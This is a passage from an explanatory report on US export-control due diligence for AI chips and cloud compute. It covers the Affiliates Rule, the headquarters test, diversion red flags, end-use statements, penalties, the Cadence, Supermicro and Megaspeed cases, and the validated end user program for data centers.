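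This makes sense if the 50% threshold is a substitute for a test of control. An owner with 60% of B can normally decide how B votes its shares in C, so its influence does not shrink in proportion to its financial interest. But the substitute is imperfect, because a company can control another without owning half of it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that a listed company's control does not bring another company under the rule if ownership is below 50%. BIS instead treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag that the seller has to investigate further.

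The rule also added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, for sellers that know a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much. The seller must determine the percentage, apply for a license or find an exception that fits. A license application must explain how the seller tried to determine the percentage and why it failed. BIS can impose penalties under strict liability, so a seller could be penalized even if it did not know about a listed owner higher up the chain.

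USCBC (2025), the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business with China, objected that this unreasonably burdened sellers in places where companies disclose little. It wrote that its members were pausing or ending business even in harmless goods because ownership information was incomplete or impossible to get. It asked BIS to penalize only sellers with knowledge of the ownership and to protect those that had made a commercially reasonable check.

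BIS expected the core Entity List change to produce only 170 more license applications a year. That figure does not refute the council's complaint, because a company that drops a doubtful customer never files an application. The complaint is more persuasive for ordinary goods than for AI chips. A seller of office equipment may have thousands of small foreign customers, while a company ordering AI servers for tens of millions of dollars can reasonably expect questions about its owners.

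### Whether the Affiliates Rule is in force

The Affiliates Rule is not in force in early December 2026. BIS suspended it after about six weeks, initially from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Just before the suspension ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce, so the next decision may depend as much on diplomacy as on the risk of diversion.

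For now, the older position applies to A, B and C. BIS states that a listed company's restrictions do not automatically extend to its separately incorporated subsidiaries, parents or sister companies. It still encourages sellers to confirm that such an affiliate is legally separate and that the goods will not end up with the listed company. If C is acting as a front for A, the transaction is likely to violate the export rules even without the Affiliates Rule.

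A branch, unlike a subsidiary, is legally part of the company that runs it. BIS's guidance applies the parent's restrictions to branches and mentions no geographical limit. But when BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, it described its earlier policy as covering related operations "in that same country", and ArentFox Schiff lists foreign branches among the rule's additions. A seller dealing with a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia would therefore be unwise to rely on the rule's suspension.

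A company that agrees in December to deliver servers in February could also find that the suspension has ended and the rule is back in force before the servers ship. BIS says it will consider the public comments in later rulemaking, so the rule could return in a different form. It is safer to trace the customer's ownership now as if the 50% test applied.

### The headquarters test

The headquarters test for AI chips is separate from the Affiliates Rule and remains in force. It applies even if nobody in the ownership chain is on a list. A customer can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

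| Imaginary customer | Headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau? | Covered by the Affiliates Rule, if it were in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of an unlisted company in Shenzhen | Yes | No |
| Turkish subsidiary of a listed Turkish company | No | Yes |
| Japanese company half owned by a family in Osaka, with two listed Chinese shareholders at 25% each | Probably not | Yes |
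| Singapore company with local founders at 70% and a listed Chinese shareholder at 30% | No | No, but the stake is a red flag |

If A is in Shenzhen and C is in Japan, the seller needs a license to fill C's order for advanced AI chips even during the suspension, because C's ultimate parent is in China. The suspension does matter if C orders ordinary networking equipment that the seller could otherwise ship to Japan without a license. In December, the seller does not need a license for that order solely because of A's ownership. If the Affiliates Rule returns unchanged, the seller will need one, provided that A's entry on the Entity List covers the equipment.

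A parent company's registered address may not show where it is headquartered. Tencent is headquartered in Shenzhen, but its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, so a seller that checked only the place of registration would classify Tencent as a Cayman business. Better evidence includes annual reports, stock exchange filings, and the locations of the parent's main office, senior executives, and board meetings. A company that has recently announced a move from China to Singapore needs a closer look, because it can change its address faster than it can move its management.

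### What the November 2026 rule asks about ownership

Under the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explicitly requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes looking for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in a D:5 country or Macau.

Under the headquarters test, a 20% Chinese shareholder would not normally make a Norwegian company Chinese. But the seller is still expected to identify that shareholder, because a stake that looks minor may be part of a larger one. If the Norwegian company has four 20% shareholders that all belong to the same Shenzhen group, the group owns 80% and is probably the ultimate parent.

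"Any" ownership, read literally, would include a few shares that an investor in Shanghai bought on a stock exchange. No seller can trace every such holding in a public company, and most of these shareholders could not influence what the company does with its chips. Sellers will probably stop checking below some percentage, and the duty would be easier to follow if BIS published one. A percentage would not work for control, which can come from voting rights, the power to appoint directors, a loan or a contract. Many Chinese internet groups, for instance, control businesses through contracts instead of owning the shares. The Affiliates Rule would not cover such a relationship unless ownership also reached 50%, but the November rule requires sellers to look for it.

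The license requirement depends on the seller's "knowledge", but a seller cannot avoid it by asking few questions. If the customer's website names a parent company in Beijing and the seller never looked at the site, having no record of the parent on file is a poor defense.

### Renewing the check

Screening results go out of date. BIS can add a company to the Entity List on any day, shareholders can sell their stakes, and a customer can move its headquarters. AI servers can arrive many months after they are ordered, so a seller needs to screen the customer again immediately before shipping. It should do the same before sending replacement chips or expanding the installation.

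The US-China Business Council asked for a "365-day reliance period" under the Affiliates Rule so that a company could rely on a reasonable ownership check for a year. This would make screening predictable, but a restricted group could buy a customer the day after a check and receive chips for almost twelve months. Requiring a new investigation before every small delivery would be too burdensome. A sensible compromise is to screen names daily with software, repeat the full ownership search once a year, and bring that search forward if the customer's name, directors, shareholders or paying company changes.

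Data center operators also have reason to repeat their checks because an existing tenant that comes under a Chinese parent company can put them over the November rule's threshold. An operator can use the rental contract to require tenants to report a change of ownership before it happens, and can compare their answers with public records.

### Cloud accounts and Egan and Heim's proposal

A buyer of AI servers usually negotiates for weeks, which leaves time for all these steps, but a cloud customer can open an account online and start renting computers within minutes. Most of these customers run websites, store files or test software, and a full ownership search on each would cost far more than many of them spend.

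*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, an October 2023 paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that the US government require KYC checks only for customers using enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. Cloud companies would identify these customers, report high-risk ones and keep records. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed, so that the scheme continued to cover the leading models without burdening ordinary developers.

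Egan and Heim also argued that the cloud allows more precise control than a ban on selling chips. A seller cannot take back a chip after delivery, but a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut off access at any time. Their scheme would have made it easier to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy.

A threshold works only if the cloud company can recognize the same customer under different names. A developer could reach the threshold through ten accounts that each use a tenth of it, and the company would need some information about customers below the threshold to discover that the accounts belong to one customer. The problem is worse when a customer uses several cloud companies, because none of them can see what it rents from the others. A light check on every customer, with a thorough one for large users, would be more practical than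 no check below the threshold.

### The proposed IaaS rule

The Commerce Department took a much broader approach to identity in a rule it proposed on January 29, 2024, for US companies that offer infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of raw computing, storage and networking. The proposal originated in an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after foreign hackers had repeatedly rented American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added provisions on foreign resellers and on reports of AI training.

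Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. It would first determine whether a customer was American or foreign, and then collect a set of information about every foreign customer:

- the name, address, email address and telephone number
- the means and source of payment, such as a card or account number
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with dates and times
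- for a company, the country of its registration, its main place of business and its beneficial owners

The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owned or controlled at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. This definition differs from the Affiliates Rule in its ownership threshold and in counting control. It also differs from the headquarters test because it covers the people at the end of the ownership chain rather than the location of the parent company's main office. A cloud company could have met the proposal's requirements by recording the name and address of a customer's founder without recording where the parent company was run.

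Providers could have verified identity with documents, such as a passport or company registration, or by other means, such as checking the information against a public or commercial database. The method would have had to suit the risk and give the provider a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. The program would also have had to set out what the provider would do if verification failed, including when it would refuse or close an account. Providers would have kept the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and certified their programs to Commerce every year. A provider with an approved program to deter abuse of its services could have applied for an exemption from the identification requirements.

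Foreign resellers would have been subject to the same checks through their American suppliers. A Brazilian company reselling an American provider's computing, for example, would have needed its own identification program. The American provider would have had to make sure the reseller had one, and end the relationship if the reseller did not comply. Collecting so much information drew objections over privacy and cost.

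The proposal set a threshold only for its AI training reports. A provider would have had to report to Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have identified the customer and described the training run, including its expected dates, number of operations and type of chip. Commerce planned to define the covered models in later guidance. Until it did, Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ total operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second.

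These conditions would have missed models that matter to export controls. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion parameters active for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of the limit. The cluster condition was also high. Meeting it would have taken roughly 50,000 H100s, even at their 8-bit speed, whereas 757 fit under the November 2026 threshold.

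The public comment period ended on April 29, 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration left office. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had been the basis for the training reports. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so Commerce was still under instruction to write rules on identity checks. The proposal appears never to have become binding. A cloud company that follows the November 2026 rule is therefore complying with chip controls, not with a general duty to identify foreign account holders.

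### What the large cloud companies ask for

Ordinary online sign-up at the large cloud companies collects much less than the proposal would have required. Amazon Web Services asks for an email address, contact details and a payment card, and sends a code to the customer's phone. Microsoft also asks new Azure customers for a phone number and a card. Google Cloud asks for a Google account and a payment method, and its sign-up page has described the card as a way to make sure a new customer is not a robot. Oracle asks for an address, a phone number and a card, and refuses prepaid and virtual cards, which are harder to connect to a person.

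These checks show that somebody controls a phone and can pay, but not who owns the customer or where its parent is headquartered. The companies partly fill this gap with contracts. Under Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, customers promise that neither they nor any party that owns or controls them is on a list of restricted parties, including the Entity List. But a company in Singapore with an unlisted parent in Shenzhen can truthfully make that promise. Beyond the sign-up checks, the companies also screen customers against government lists, may ask for more documents if something looks wrong, and usually negotiate large contracts directly with the customer.

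Cloud companies could collect more at sign-up if the law required it. India's cybersecurity agency issued directions in April 2022 that require them to keep customers' verified names and addresses, reasons for renting, and "ownership pattern". Amazon asks its Indian customers for identity documents. Microsoft has supported the general idea in the United States. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published in May 2023, it suggested that operators of AI data centers should have to know their customers when they provide computing for the most powerful models.

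New accounts generally cannot rent large numbers of AI chips until the cloud company raises a limit called a quota. Whenever a business customer requests a higher quota, the company could ask for the name and headquarters of the customer's ultimate parent. Customers who only host websites would not face this extra check.

Checking only the largest customers may not be enough under the November rule. If BIS counts all Chinese-headquartered tenants in a data center together, 100 small companies with eight H100s each would exceed the limit, though none would stand out by size. The operator would need to know the headquarters of every company that rents even one server with advanced chips.

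## Looking for warning signs and acting on them

The seller also compares the order with what it knows about the customer, including whether the customer has a use for the chips, a place to run them and its own money to pay for them. It does this because a company that intends to pass its chips to someone else can still have an ordinary name, a genuine registration and no Chinese owners, so checking lists and registers won't reveal its intention.

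### BIS's general guidance

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, part of the EAR since 1996, sets out the basic procedure. The seller looks for red flags, asks about any it finds, and then reconsiders everything it has learned. If the customer has a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. If not, the seller should either drop the transaction or give BIS the facts, usually in a license application, and wait. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding of "knowledge".

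If there are no red flags, a seller can generally rely on what the customer says without verifying it. But BIS warns companies not to "self-blind". A company can't tell its sales staff to avoid discussing end use and then plead ignorance. One employee's knowledge may also count as the company's, so BIS wants firms to have procedures that bring such information to senior officials.

The supplement lists 29 red flags, although BIS has suspended the last one, which concerns listed owners whose stakes are unknown. Some could apply to sales of almost any product, as when a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. Others concern chip factories or military parts. On May 13, 2025, BIS published 11 more specifically for AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*.

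The 2025 guidance also recommends that sellers check new customers before any doubt arises, by looking up when they were founded, tracing their owners and asking for a signed end-use statement. The November 2026 rule, however, requires "robust due diligence", so a seller of AI chips can no longer safely take a customer's word just because nothing looks wrong.

### Warning signs about the customer

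Most of the red flags concern the buyer. The table lists the main ones from both documents, each with the kind of answer that would normally satisfy a careful seller.

| Red flag | What it may mean | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | It was set up to buy for companies that the controls cut off | Accounts, known investors and contracts with real users |
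| Its purchases rose sharply after October 2022 | It is buying for someone else | New data center space and customers that match the growth |
| The order does not fit its line of business | It is a front | A specific project, with staff who can run it |
| It has little online presence, or its English website differs from the version in another language | It barely exists, or hides part of its business from foreign suppliers | References from suppliers and landlords, and an explanation of the differences |
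| The end user's address is a home, a law office or a virtual office | Nobody will use the chips there | The address of the data center and a contract for space in it |
| It won't identify its headquarters or ultimate parent | The parent is in China or another D:5 country | Ownership records from an independent source |
| Its senior managers also work for a company on the Entity List | It has taken over the listed company's business | Proof that the businesses are separate, or a license |
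| It doesn't know what the product can do, or offers cash where buyers normally borrow | The real buyer is someone else | The source of the money and a meeting with the technical team |

ChatGPT appeared a month after the October 2022 controls, and legitimate demand for the chips they restricted rose sharply. Nvidia's data center revenue grew from $15 billion in fiscal 2023 to $115 billion in fiscal 2025, so nearly every large customer's purchases must have "significantly increased". Many neoclouds had never bought an advanced chip before 2022. These two red flags therefore apply to many honest companies and are useful mainly in combination with others. A two-year-old company with well-known investors and a half-finished data center is not unusual, but a seller has good reason to stop if the company has neither and won't name its customers.

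By contrast, a buyer's refusal to identify its ultimate parent is serious on its own, because the seller must know the parent to determine whether it needs a license. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeats the point and notes that the headquarters test has been in force since November 17, 2023. A buyer with an innocent reason for secrecy, such as an unannounced investment, can disclose the investor in confidence.

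Sellers also need to compare new customers with those they have turned away. BIS treats it as a red flag when a new customer requests a product originally designed for a company now on the Entity List. The same reasoning applies to companies on a vendor's own blocklist. If a vendor refuses an order for 1,000 servers and a new customer asks for 1,000 identical ones a few weeks later, the vendor should find out whether the two buyers are connected.

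### Warning signs about the shipment

The most important question about a shipment is where the machines will be installed. BIS treats an unknown delivery or installation address as a red flag. It does the same when the final recipient would have little need for AI servers, such as a bank, a mail center or a freight forwarder. A forwarder may be only the first stop, where the goods clear customs. The seller can resolve the concern by getting the name and address of the next recipient and confirming the delivery directly with the data center.

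Vague delivery dates and unusual shipping routes are also warning signs, though vague dates can be innocent because data centers often open late. A customer whose building is unfinished may still want its servers early because supplies are short. The seller can ask for the construction schedule and deliver in stages as the halls open. This puts little burden on an honest customer and limits how many servers the seller has delivered if the customer turns out to be dishonest.

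A buyer that declines installation, training or maintenance may not want the vendor's engineers to see where the machines are. But large cloud companies also decline these services because they have their own engineers, so the vendor should ask who will do the work. A customer with a real data center can usually answer at once.

Another red flag is a purchaser with an address in a country where the chips would need a license. Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi orders servers for a data center in France. The sale may not need a license if the servers go to France and the company has no parent in a D:5 country. A contract with the French data center, confirmed by its operator, would remove most of the doubt. If the servers are going to Abu Dhabi, the sale needs a license regardless of the buyer's explanation.

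### Warning signs about the data center

AI servers use so much electricity that a seller can check a customer's stated plans by comparing the power the order needs with the power available at the customer's site. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. An order for 500 of them needs up to 5.1 megawatts for the servers alone, or about 6.6 megawatts if cooling and other equipment add 30%. A customer with a 2-megawatt site can't run them all there. It may have a second site or plan to expand, but it should be able to show a lease or a letter from the power company.

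Sellers have to check a site's cooling as well as its power supply. A GB200 rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so it can't run in a hall that has enough electricity but only air cooling. Sellers also have to ask how much of the site's capacity is free, because a real 10-megawatt data center may already be full, and two buyers may claim the same empty hall.

BIS recommends getting a written statement from the data center, not just the customer. The data center should confirm that it can run the type of server ordered and that the end user has permission to operate there. If the customer only rents space there, the statement gives the seller confirmation from a second party. It gives much less assurance if the same people own both.

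BIS also advises more scrutiny of data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers, because they could train AI models for companies in countries of concern. On the assumptions above, 10 megawatts would power about 6,000 H100s, eight times the number that fits under the November 2026 rule's threshold for serving companies from China and other D:5 countries. An operator could cross that threshold with 95 eight-chip servers, which would draw about 1.3 megawatts. A seller that gave extra scrutiny only to sites above 10 megawatts would therefore miss many of the data centers that the new rule covers.

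The rule changes the meaning of another red flag from 2025, which is that a cloud provider cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. Because the new control applies only above a threshold, a seller whose customer says it has Chinese tenants needs to know how much computing power they rent. A list showing where each tenant's ultimate parent is headquartered and how much computing power the tenant uses would normally provide this information.

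The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule mentions no new red flags. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule abolishes a controlled class of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The AI Diffusion Rule's red flag for cloud companies depended on that class, so it now has little use.

### End-use statements

An end-use statement records what the customer has promised. BIS suggests including the customer's name, address, line of business and role in the transaction, and where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The customer also says whether it will use the goods itself, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power, and names the next buyer if it plans to resell. The statement lists the goods with their classification numbers and gives the delivery and installation addresses. A named person signs it and gives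 a telephone number and email address.

The customer also promises to obey the EAR and to pass the requirements on to its own customers. Under the 2025 guidance, a cloud provider should state that it is not giving companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to the chips for training AI models. A provider with a few Chinese tenants can't truthfully say this, even if it stays below the November rule's threshold. It could instead state how much computing power those tenants have and promise to tell the seller before the total crosses the threshold.

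A dishonest customer can sign a false statement, so the statement is most useful as a list of facts to check. If the customer writes that it will install 400 servers at a site, the seller can call the site's operator, look up its power supply and check the customer's headquarters address against the company register. BIS tells sellers to look for customers whose line of business does not match the goods or whose phone number is from the wrong country. A refusal to answer questions may also be a red flag.

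If a customer's answers turn out to be false, the statement also gives the seller a reason to cancel the contract and helps show that the customer deceived it. But the statement won't protect a seller whose own files contradict it. If a salesperson has an email about a buyer in Shenzhen, a form naming an end user in Singapore is weak evidence of good faith.

### Visiting the site before the sale

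BIS calls site visits a best practice and accepts independent certified auditors as an alternative. Before the sale, a visitor can check that the building exists, that its power and cooling match the order, and that the operator knows the customer. The visitor should also ask which other customers have reserved the same space. Photographs from the buyer are a poor substitute because they may show someone else's data center.

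A site visit costs little compared with a $100 million order, but it makes less sense for one server going to a hospital. For small orders, a video call with the operator and a copy of the lease may be enough. Even a thorough visit shows only that the customer could run the machines at the site. Confirming that they arrive and stay there requires inspections after delivery.

### What the vendor does when it has a doubt

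The vendor should first put every order from the customer and its affiliates on hold, not only the suspicious one, since a salesperson could otherwise ship the same machines under another order number. Someone who doesn't earn a commission on the sale should decide when to lift the hold.

The seller then asks the customer a specific question. Suppose a Portuguese company orders 200 H100 servers for a site with 1 megawatt of power, when the servers alone need just over 2. The seller asks where the other megawatt will come from, because it can check the answer, whereas the company will just say yes if asked to "confirm compliance". If the company says it has leased a second hall, the seller asks for the lease and calls the landlord. The seller can release the order if the landlord confirms the lease, but if the landlord has never heard of the company, that is a much more serious warning sign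 than the power shortage.

The seller records the question, the answer, the evidence and the decision-maker's name. The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years. A note reading only "resolved" is of little use later, because BIS will want to know why the seller found the explanation credible. A record of a refusal is just as valuable because it helps colleagues recognize the same customer under another name.

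If the doubt remains, the seller can refuse the order or apply for a license. An application makes sense when the facts are clear but their legal effect is not, for example if a Norwegian company has a large Chinese shareholder. It makes less sense when the seller thinks the customer is lying, because BIS will have the same unreliable information. Banks have to report suspicious transactions, but the EAR generally don't require a seller to report a refused order, although it may send BIS a tip. A customer that fails one vendor's screening can therefore try another vendor, which may not know about the refusal.

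Doubts can also arise after delivery. BIS treats a request to service, install or upgrade a product as a red flag when it is unclear whether someone obtained the license the product needed. A server maker that suspects diversion should stop sending replacement parts and software until it knows where the machines are. A cloud company can suspend the customer's account. Both need contracts that allow these steps. An abrupt suspension can seriously harm an innocent customer, so a cloud company may want to stop adding capacity first and give the customer a short deadline to explain.

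If the vendor finds that it has probably broken the rules, it can make a voluntary self-disclosure to BIS. It sends a brief first notice and normally has 180 days to submit a full account. In the most serious civil cases, disclosure cuts the starting point for the penalty to no more than half the legal maximum. If the vendor deliberately hides a significant violation, BIS counts that against it. If the violation may have been willful, the vendor also has to consider a separate disclosure to the Justice Department. Even after disclosing, the vendor may need BIS's permission to keep servicing the goods involved.

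### Penalties and the Cadence settlement

A willful violation of US export controls can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 (last adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI hardware, twice the transaction value is nearly always greater, because it exceeds the fixed amount for any transaction above about $187,000, and one eight-chip server usually costs more than that. The maximum civil penalty for a violation involving a $30 million order is $60 million.

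BIS can also take away a company's export privileges, which bars the company from transactions involving goods under the EAR. For a server maker with foreign customers, that could be worse than any fine.

The case of Cadence Design Systems, the chip-design software company that agreed to pay $140 million in July 2025, shows how a company can be held responsible for what its employees know. Cadence's customer in China called itself Central South CAD Center, an alias of the National University of Defense Technology. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because of its work on supercomputers. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the customer with chip-design software and hardware, through at least 56 unlicensed exports worth about $45 million.

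A name search could have missed the alias, but some Cadence employees knew about it. In May 2015 the company's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Employees in China also hid the connection from the company's export compliance staff. Cadence ended the relationship in 2020, when it found the link to the university through its own checks. It later pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. It received some credit for cooperation but none for voluntary self-disclosure.

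Cadence's penalty was about three times the value of the exports. It would probably have been much smaller if the sales staff had raised the matter in 2015, when the company could still have stopped most of the shipments. A better search program would not have been enough, because employees were hiding what they knew about the customer from the people who ran the searches.

### The charges against Supermicro's co-founder

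In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of a US server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* doesn't name the company, but news organizations have identified it as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), which is not a defendant.

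The buyer, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia, ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told its executives what to order and that the servers then went to customers in China without a license. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly created records that falsely presented the buyer as the end user, and had non-working replicas ready when inspectors came.

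The company's compliance team could have tested the buyer's story by estimating how much power the servers would need. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000, $2.5 billion bought about 8,300 servers, which would need some 85 megawatts before cooling. Few companies in Southeast Asia had that much power ready for AI in 2024. The team could also have asked for the data center's name and electricity contract, then called the operator to check the story without relying on the buyer's own records.

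The manufacturer held an audit in August 2025 at a warehouse the buyer rented. Servers can spend months in storage for innocent reasons, but they lose value quickly, and a buyer storing hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of them should be able to show where they will go next. The rush in the spring was also ambiguous, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply from May 15, 2025, which gave honest buyers a reason to hurry too.

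Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports that Liaw left the board after the charges. Supermicro says it is cooperating with the investigation and that the alleged conduct broke its policies. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). His plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw or Chang.

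*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues that industry self-policing has limits. The allegations support that view, although prosecutors describe the compliance team as a target of the deception. The team audited the buyer, but one of the company's most senior executives was allegedly helping the buyer deceive it. Investigating a founder who sits on the board is much harder for a compliance team than asking a salesperson for more documents. The team needs the power to stop any sale and a way to reach independent directors without going through management.

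The November 2026 rule requires a license for several Southeast Asian countries, so a similar buyer would probably have to convince BIS as well as the vendor. But BIS would rely on much the same documents, and prosecutors say the conspirators also staged replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025, rents out AI computing power and split off from a Chinese video game company in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia technology. A headline alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China.

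Several of BIS's red flags applied to Megaspeed. It was a new company with past ties to China, bought chips on a huge scale and rented computing power to others. None of this was illegal, and many honest neoclouds were just as new. But it justified asking who the tenants were, who had paid for the chips and whether the data centers could run them all.

Supermicro's compliance department put Megaspeed on hold in late February 2025, according to an expanded indictment that prosecutors published on December 8, 2026. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list about three months after that hold. It is not publicly known whether Supermicro told Nvidia about the hold, and no general rule required it to. If Nvidia didn't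 know, it lacked one of the best warnings available.

Prosecutors allege that the hold failed even inside Supermicro. They say Liaw asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. The order was allegedly for Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman whom the new indictment adds to the case. Prosecutors accuse him of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers, using his own companies to hide the real buyers, and arranging the shipments to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Megaspeed near the top, but the charges are against Shao, Liaw and Chang, not the company.

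If the allegation is true, a search for "Megaspeed" would not have stopped the order. Supermicro would have had to notice that a new Japanese customer wanted a very large number of servers soon after Supermicro had refused someone else, and then ask about the customer's funding and data center. Even that might have failed if Liaw had answered the questions.

Megaspeed says that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. Shao is a fugitive, probably in China. Nvidia says it has no proof against Megaspeed, but on December 3 Jensen Huang promised senators that the company would investigate further. The indictment came five days later. It doesn't necessarily contradict Nvidia's statement, since the servers at issue allegedly came from another vendor under other companies' names, and Nvidia might not have connected them with Megaspeed. But it shows that a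 seller that finds nothing in its own records has little reason to be reassured.

The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang has also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025 and is not related to him. Gooding's *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* reports that US intelligence officials flagged her as a potential Chinese spy. Ordinary customer screening could not have uncovered that. The indictment doesn't name her or accuse her of wrongdoing, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

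The relationship was still a conflict of interest, and the company could have handled it without any secret information. An executive with a personal tie to a customer should disclose it and leave decisions about that customer to others, and the board has to hold the chief executive to the same rule. Otherwise, staff reviewing the customer may have to choose between asking awkward questions and pleasing their boss. Nvidia has since tightened its approvals.

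## Building and using a list of approved customers

Nvidia has reportedly tightened its approvals by drawing up a whitelist of customers. Normally, a seller screens a customer after it places an order, looking for reasons to refuse. With a whitelist, the seller screens the customer before accepting any order, and a company can't buy anything until it has shown that it has a site, real users and acceptable owners. If the evidence is unclear, the seller can leave the company off the list rather than decide whether its doubts justify losing a sale.

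Approving customers in advance saves work when they order often, because they don't have to explain their data centers every time. But the seller still has to repeat its ownership checks and compare each order with what it approved. A company approved on the basis of a plan for 200 servers in Malaysia still needs to explain an order for 3,000. Approval also makes a company more useful as a front. For example, the Japanese company that allegedly ordered servers on Megaspeed's behalf would have been more useful for that scheme if it had already been on an approved list.

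### The government's list of data centers

The US government has kept a list of "validated end users" (VEUs) since 2007. Exporters can ship a VEU the goods named in its approval without applying for a license each time. The program originally covered China and India, and its members have included the Chinese subsidiaries of chip designer AMD and chip-equipment maker Applied Materials.

BIS opened the program to data centers on October 2, 2024. Its rule in the Federal Register (2024) covers any country where advanced AI chips need a license, except those in Group D:5. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS promised a "thorough" review of each operator. The data center or a company that wants to supply it can apply, using the procedure for requesting an advisory opinion. The application lists the goods by classification number and includes:

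- the data center's current and potential customers, unless a law forbids it to name them
- its business dealings and corporate ties with parties on the Entity List and other US restricted lists
- the physical security at each site and the rules on which employees may enter or log in
- a cybersecurity plan and, for a cloud company, the way it identifies tenants and manages their access
- a technology control plan showing how much computing power each use requires
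- the network design, the service providers and a plan for keeping prohibited vendors out of the supply chain
- its export control training and compliance procedures

The technology control plan lets officials compare the number of chips with the work the operator expects to do. For these applications, BIS used an existing paperwork estimate of 29.4 minutes each, which can't be realistic for a file that includes a cybersecurity plan and a list of future customers.

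A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviews the application. It considers the operator's export control record, its relationships with US and foreign companies and its ability to prevent misuse of the computing power, and it may inspect the site before deciding. The committee must vote unanimously to approve an operator but can remove one by majority vote. An operator can't qualify unless its government also assures the United States that the technology will be safe and secure.

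BIS sends a successful applicant a letter that lists the permitted goods and the conditions. One condition BIS gives as an example is a promise not to supply computing power above set thresholds to countries of concern. A similar limit now applies generally under the November 2026 rule.

### Duties after approval

An approved data center must report to BIS every January and July. The report covers its chip inventory, when the chips arrived and who received them, how the data center is using its computing power, and what each current customer does with its share. The operator must also report important changes promptly and let officials inspect its records on site.

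The approval covers particular data centers as well as the company that runs them. The operator may move chips to another of its approved sites in the same country, but it needs separate permission to send them abroad and cannot use the program to transfer them to another company. This makes the approval harder to exploit than one that covers only the company.

Before the first shipment, the exporter must obtain the data center's signed certification about end use and compliance, and it must notify the data center in writing which goods it is shipping under the program. If the exporter ships from one foreign country to another, it must also report to BIS twice a year.

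A company that is refused a place on the list can still receive chips under ordinary licenses, and the refusal creates no new license requirement. BIS can change, suspend or revoke an approval in whole or in part.

### The program's legal status and use

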